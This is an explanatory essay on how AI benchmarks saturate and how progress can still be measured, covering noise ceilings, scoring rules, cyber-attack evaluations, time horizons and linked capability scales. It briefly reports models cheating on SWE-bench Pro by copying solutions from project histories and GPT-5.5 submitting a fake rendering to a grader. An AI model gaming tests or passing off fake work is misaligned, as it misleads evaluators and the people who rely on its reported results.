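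The most surprising claim is that keeping the questions secret doesn't help prevent saturation. Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, but only four of the 60 were private. Even if secrecy halved the share that saturate, from a half to a quarter, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or more of the four saturated. The study therefore gives little reason to stop hiding test questions, though it shows that some hidden tests saturate anyway.

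Saturation can be a good sign. Akhtar and colleagues argue that if the best models all score near the top of a fair and thorough benchmark, they may simply have mastered the task. But it is hard to know whether a benchmark is thorough, because models with equal scores may still differ in how well they handle unusual cases.

### Noise ceilings

The highest score a perfect model can reach on a benchmark, called the noise ceiling, is often below 100%. Even a perfect model will lose points if the answer key contains mistakes or the grader rejects correct work.

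SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

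They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the description covered only one.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, which puts the noise ceiling at roughly 84%. A model that scored 80.9% therefore had only about 3 points left to gain, although it was 19 points short of 100%. The problems outside the audit are unlikely to lower the ceiling much, since o3 solved them consistently.

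A model can get past a noise ceiling if its training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, so the last few points on the benchmark had become partly a test of memory.

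OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 27.4% of its 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If a model solves every valid task but fails every broken one, it scores about 70%, which is the benchmark's noise ceiling.

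The best score, 80.3%, was already higher than 70%. To reach it, a model that passed every sound task would also have had to pass about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of tasks, and those tasks raise scores instead of lowering the ceiling. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories. The 70% figure is therefore a rough guide, and a score well above it is a reason to check how the model achieved it.

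### What testers have retired

The firm Artificial Analysis lists 14 "legacy" evaluations in its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. They include GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test), AIME 2025 (a school mathematics competition) and the original Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard expert questions).

Benchmarks on the list weren't necessarily saturated, since newer versions have replaced several of them. The best score Agarwal and Jain found on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2026 was 64.7%, for a model that could use tools. The exam's replacement, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions that its creators cleaned and refined, which suggests that faulty questions were part of the reason for the change.

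Another way to renew a benchmark is to remove the questions that every model gets right. The second version of CritPt has 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis now uses 40 of them in its main index, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Removing these problems makes differences between models look larger without adding any information. If two models solve 50 and 60 of the 70 problems, their scores are 71% and 86%. On the harder 40, they score 50% and 75%, but the difference is still 10 problems. To separate the models better, the test would need new problems that some of them fail.

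Changes like these make scores from different years hard to compare. Although the models had not become worse, the top scores on Artificial Analysis's overall index fell from 73 to 50 or below when it introduced version 4.0, as VentureBeat reported.

### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps

Stricter grading also moves scores away from the ceiling. GDP.pdf tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. It has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, or about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a best score of 33.2%, for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 26.2%. If all criteria were equally hard and independent, those scores would correspond to meeting roughly 92% and 90% of the criteria, so grading each criterion separately might put both models close to the ceiling.

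All-or-nothing scoring creates a floor for weaker models. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a model's success rate per step rises steadily from 50% to 70%, its score on this test will barely change. At 50%, it would most likely score exactly zero on 200 tasks. Another 20-point rise, to 90% per step, takes the score from about 3% to 35%, which looks like a sudden leap.

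In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this abruptness could come from how the abilities were measured. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the improvement became much smoother. They also used larger test sets and found that small models with apparent scores of zero were doing better than chance.

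Wei replied that people often need exact answers, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. Partial credit can show steady progress, but the model still becomes useful rather suddenly. Later work also found jumps that remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) reported that on some tasks, models stayed at chance level until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the score was continuous. The scoring rule therefore explains only some sudden jumps, so each one needs checking.

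The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks. A complete attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had never finished, but it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. The rate of complete attacks therefore rose from 0% to 30%, while the average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%.

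The jump was far bigger on AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

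The advance is real, but these success rates can't show its size. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been one step from success or nowhere near it. The two newer models might also differ, since 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. Scores went from the test's floor to its ceiling in one generation of models, and none of the three models fell in the range where the test could have measured them well. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

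A test with several levels of difficulty is less likely to miss a difference between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on one such test, success on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so a test with only those would have shown no difference between the two.

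### When a model gets full marks on a danger test

Developers use tests like these to decide how much protection a model needs. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber abilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that early results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time".

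To show that a model is below the Critical level, a developer needs a test that the model fails and that a model at the Critical level would pass. Full marks can't rule out Critical capability, because they put no upper limit on the model's ability. If the hardest question requires less ability than the Critical level, one model with full marks could be below that level and another above it.

Full marks don't prove that a model is over the threshold, either. AISI ran its test with the models' safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real, defended network could be considerably harder to hack.

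A harder version of the same test can make some differences between models measurable again. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version built from flaws discovered in the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, a more capable model could still score higher on the newer version.

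A low score is reassuring only if the test gave the model a fair chance. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, or because the time limit was too short, a tool was broken or the grader rejected a valid attack. If every model scores zero, the developer needs evidence that a sufficiently capable attacker could pass, such as a successful attempt by human experts under the same conditions.

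## How can AI progress be measured once scores stop moving?

When a benchmark saturates, testers can write a harder one, link several tests on a common scale, measure how long a task models can complete, or require models to be right every time.

### Harder tests

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

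In October 2025, the Remote Labor Index tested six AI agents on 240 freelance projects, and each agent completed between two and six of them (0.8% to 2.5%). This was good evidence that agents couldn't yet do most of this work alone, but they completed too few projects to be ranked. Even if the best agent had completed the same two projects as the worst plus four more, the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.125).

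To compare agents that nearly always failed, graders also chose which of two agents' attempts was closer to acceptable. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Manus rated highest at 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest at 411, which implies that graders would prefer Manus's attempt about 64% of the time. The professionals' work had a rating of 1,000. These comparisons reveal differences below the test's floor, but the judgements are harder. Graders agreed 56.9% of the time when choosing between one agent, the other or a tie, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

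Scores left the floor within about a year. The Decoder lists 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, then 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A score of 41% on 240 projects has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test now clearly separates Fable 5.2 from the other two models, but scores of 41% and 44% would still be hard to tell apart.

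Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, also used stronger "scaffolding", the software that surrounds a model, according to its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

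Hard tests take a lot of human work to grade. Three people judge each piece of work and take 11.4 minutes each on average, so grading one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours of human work. AI graders would reduce that work, but 新智元 reports that they overstated Opus 4.8's score about 2.5 times and GPT-5.5's nearly three times. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering, which a grader could detect only by opening the model file and checking its geometry.

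The human graders are also hard to check when nearly all the work is bad. They agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. Agreement will be better evidence of reliable grading as more work passes, although Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. They also point out that the index leaves out projects that require talking with a client or working in a team, so an agent with full marks could still be worse than people at those.

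### Linking tests on one scale

To keep a continuous record of progress as tests change, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They use the S-shaped curve from test theory, but apply it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The table shows two benchmarks with a slope of 1.

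| Model's capability | Score on easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Score on hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The two strongest models are 4 points apart on the easy benchmark and 46 points apart on the hard one. For the two weakest, the gaps are reversed. The models are evenly spaced in capability, but each benchmark separates them well over only part of the range. On the same curve, the Remote Labor Index's rise from 2.5% to 16.1% represents a larger gain in capability (2.0 units) than its rise from 16.1% to 41.3% (1.3 units), although the first rise added about half as many points.

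Linking works only if some models take both tests. Suppose model A scores 95% on the easy benchmark and model B scores 73% on the hard one. B's capability must be one unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty, but if we don't know that difficulty, we can't tell which model is better. If the difficulty is 4, B's capability is 5, which is higher than A's 3, but if the difficulty is 1, B's capability is only 2. A third model that scored 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one would show that the difficulty is 4, provided we knew the slope. To estimate the slope as well, we would need a fourth model of different capability that had taken both tests.

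Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The formula determines only relative positions, so they fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

The linking models also need scores well away from the limits. With a slope of 1, an increase from 50% to 51% raises a model's estimated capability by 0.04 units, but an increase from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7 units, and one faulty question could make that difference. Scores near zero cause a similar problem, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of new benchmarks on which every model scores that low.

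They also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well. The two shapes differ most near the limits. A rise from 95% to 99% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 54% on the straight line, but about ten times as large on the S-curve. The data therefore can't show how much progress a few points on a nearly saturated benchmark represent. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of capability. If so, whether progress looks exponential or slowing depends partly on the choice of scale.

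The formula also describes each model with a single number. To test whether one number is enough, Ho and colleagues compared the formula's predicted scores with the actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Another analysis of essentially the same data found a second dimension, on which models score highly if they are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. One number therefore summarizes average performance reasonably well, but it can overstate or understate a particular skill.

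On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in most runs. The rate seemed to double around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but the same procedure also found accelerations in 38% of simulated data sets that contained none, which weakens the evidence for a real change.

The research group Epoch AI now publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment by the evaluation nonprofit METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on the index had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. However, Epoch AI cautions that the accelerations it has found are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not extend to other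 work. Models that rank high on the index can also fall short on practical tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. For each model, it then fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

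Because of the logarithm, every doubling of task length counts as an equal step. Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours, and each doubling lowers the logarithm of its odds of success by 0.7. Its chance of success is then 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. The hours measure how long a task takes a human, so the model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. It also fails half of the four-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on to complete them.

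*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest had been about an hour. The paper estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year.

A scale in hours has no maximum, but the estimates still have a ceiling because the task set has a longest task. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to METR (2026). Suppose a set contains ten 8-hour tasks and nothing longer, and a model solves nine of them. On a curve with the slope given above, its time horizon would be about 70 hours. If it solved eight, the estimate would fall by more than half, to about 32 hours. If it solved all ten, its horizon could be almost anything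 above 8 hours.

METR ran into this problem early in 2026. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set was nearly saturated when it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to about 13 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR has since added longer tasks, which raises the ceiling but is expensive. Having three people each attempt 50 new 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work before any model took the test.

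The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor doesn't change the trend. A bias that grows with task length might change it, for example if METR assigned better people to the harder tasks, but the blogger couldn't test this.

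Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

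Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI agents, as 新智元 reports for the Remote Labor Index. The median project in that benchmark takes humans 11.5 hours, so if a 27-hour horizon carried over, a model should complete most of the projects, but the best score so far is 41.3%.

Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, so those people no longer set a higher standard for comparison. Models can still improve at work that depends on judgement, but that work can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none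 of them useful, so that task is at its floor. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Measuring without tasks

AI progress can also be measured without tasks, which avoids the problem of running out of them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI developers use loss and other measures to set common limits, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has no pass mark and can keep falling in small steps, so it can show improvements too small to change the score on a short test.

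But loss doesn't measure what a model gains in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code, among other things. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was more capable, scoring 149 on the index against 137.

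Kaplan adds that developers could change the figure by changing the training data mix or the evaluation format, and that a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also calculates loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. All of these again require tests that are hard enough.

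### Requiring consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions easy and made the scoring stricter. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four. Each family is built around one simple task, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The researchers tested 18 models.

A model gets credit under pass@4, the most lenient score, if at least one of four tries is right, and under the strict score only if all four are. In the "family" version, the model has to be consistent across related prompts as well as repeated runs. The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, and all scored 100% on the lenient family score. Their strict family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

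Much of this extra spread comes from arithmetic. If errors were independent, a model that is right 96% of the time would answer four in a row correctly 85% of the time (0.96⁴), and a model at 98% would do so 92% of the time. The gap would grow from two points to seven, but it would add no information because anyone could calculate it from the single-try scores. Any new information has to come from repeating the questions and varying them.

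Suppose two models each average 97%. One has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong, and the other always fails the same 3% of questions. One try per question can't distinguish them, but over four tries, the first model gets about 89% of the questions right every time and the second gets 97%. The difference matters in practice because asking several times and taking the most common answer would fix most of the first model's errors and none of the second's. Varying the questions also helps, by revealing models that can handle one wording of a task but not another.

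Judging by the published scores, some failures probably appeared only when the researchers repeated the prompts. A model that gets 96% of prompts right in one run of the benchmark must get at least 84% of the families fully right, even if every error falls in a different family. The lowest strict score among the top five was 80.5%, which is below that minimum.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the strict scores don't estimate how often models fail at simple questions in general. With only 136 families, a score of 85.8% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The scores can separate the best of the five models from the worst, but not models with similar scores.

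Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If 1% of the prompts had wrong answers in the key and each was in a different family, a model that answered every prompt correctly would still fail 4% of the families. The noise ceiling would be 99% for single answers but 96% for families.
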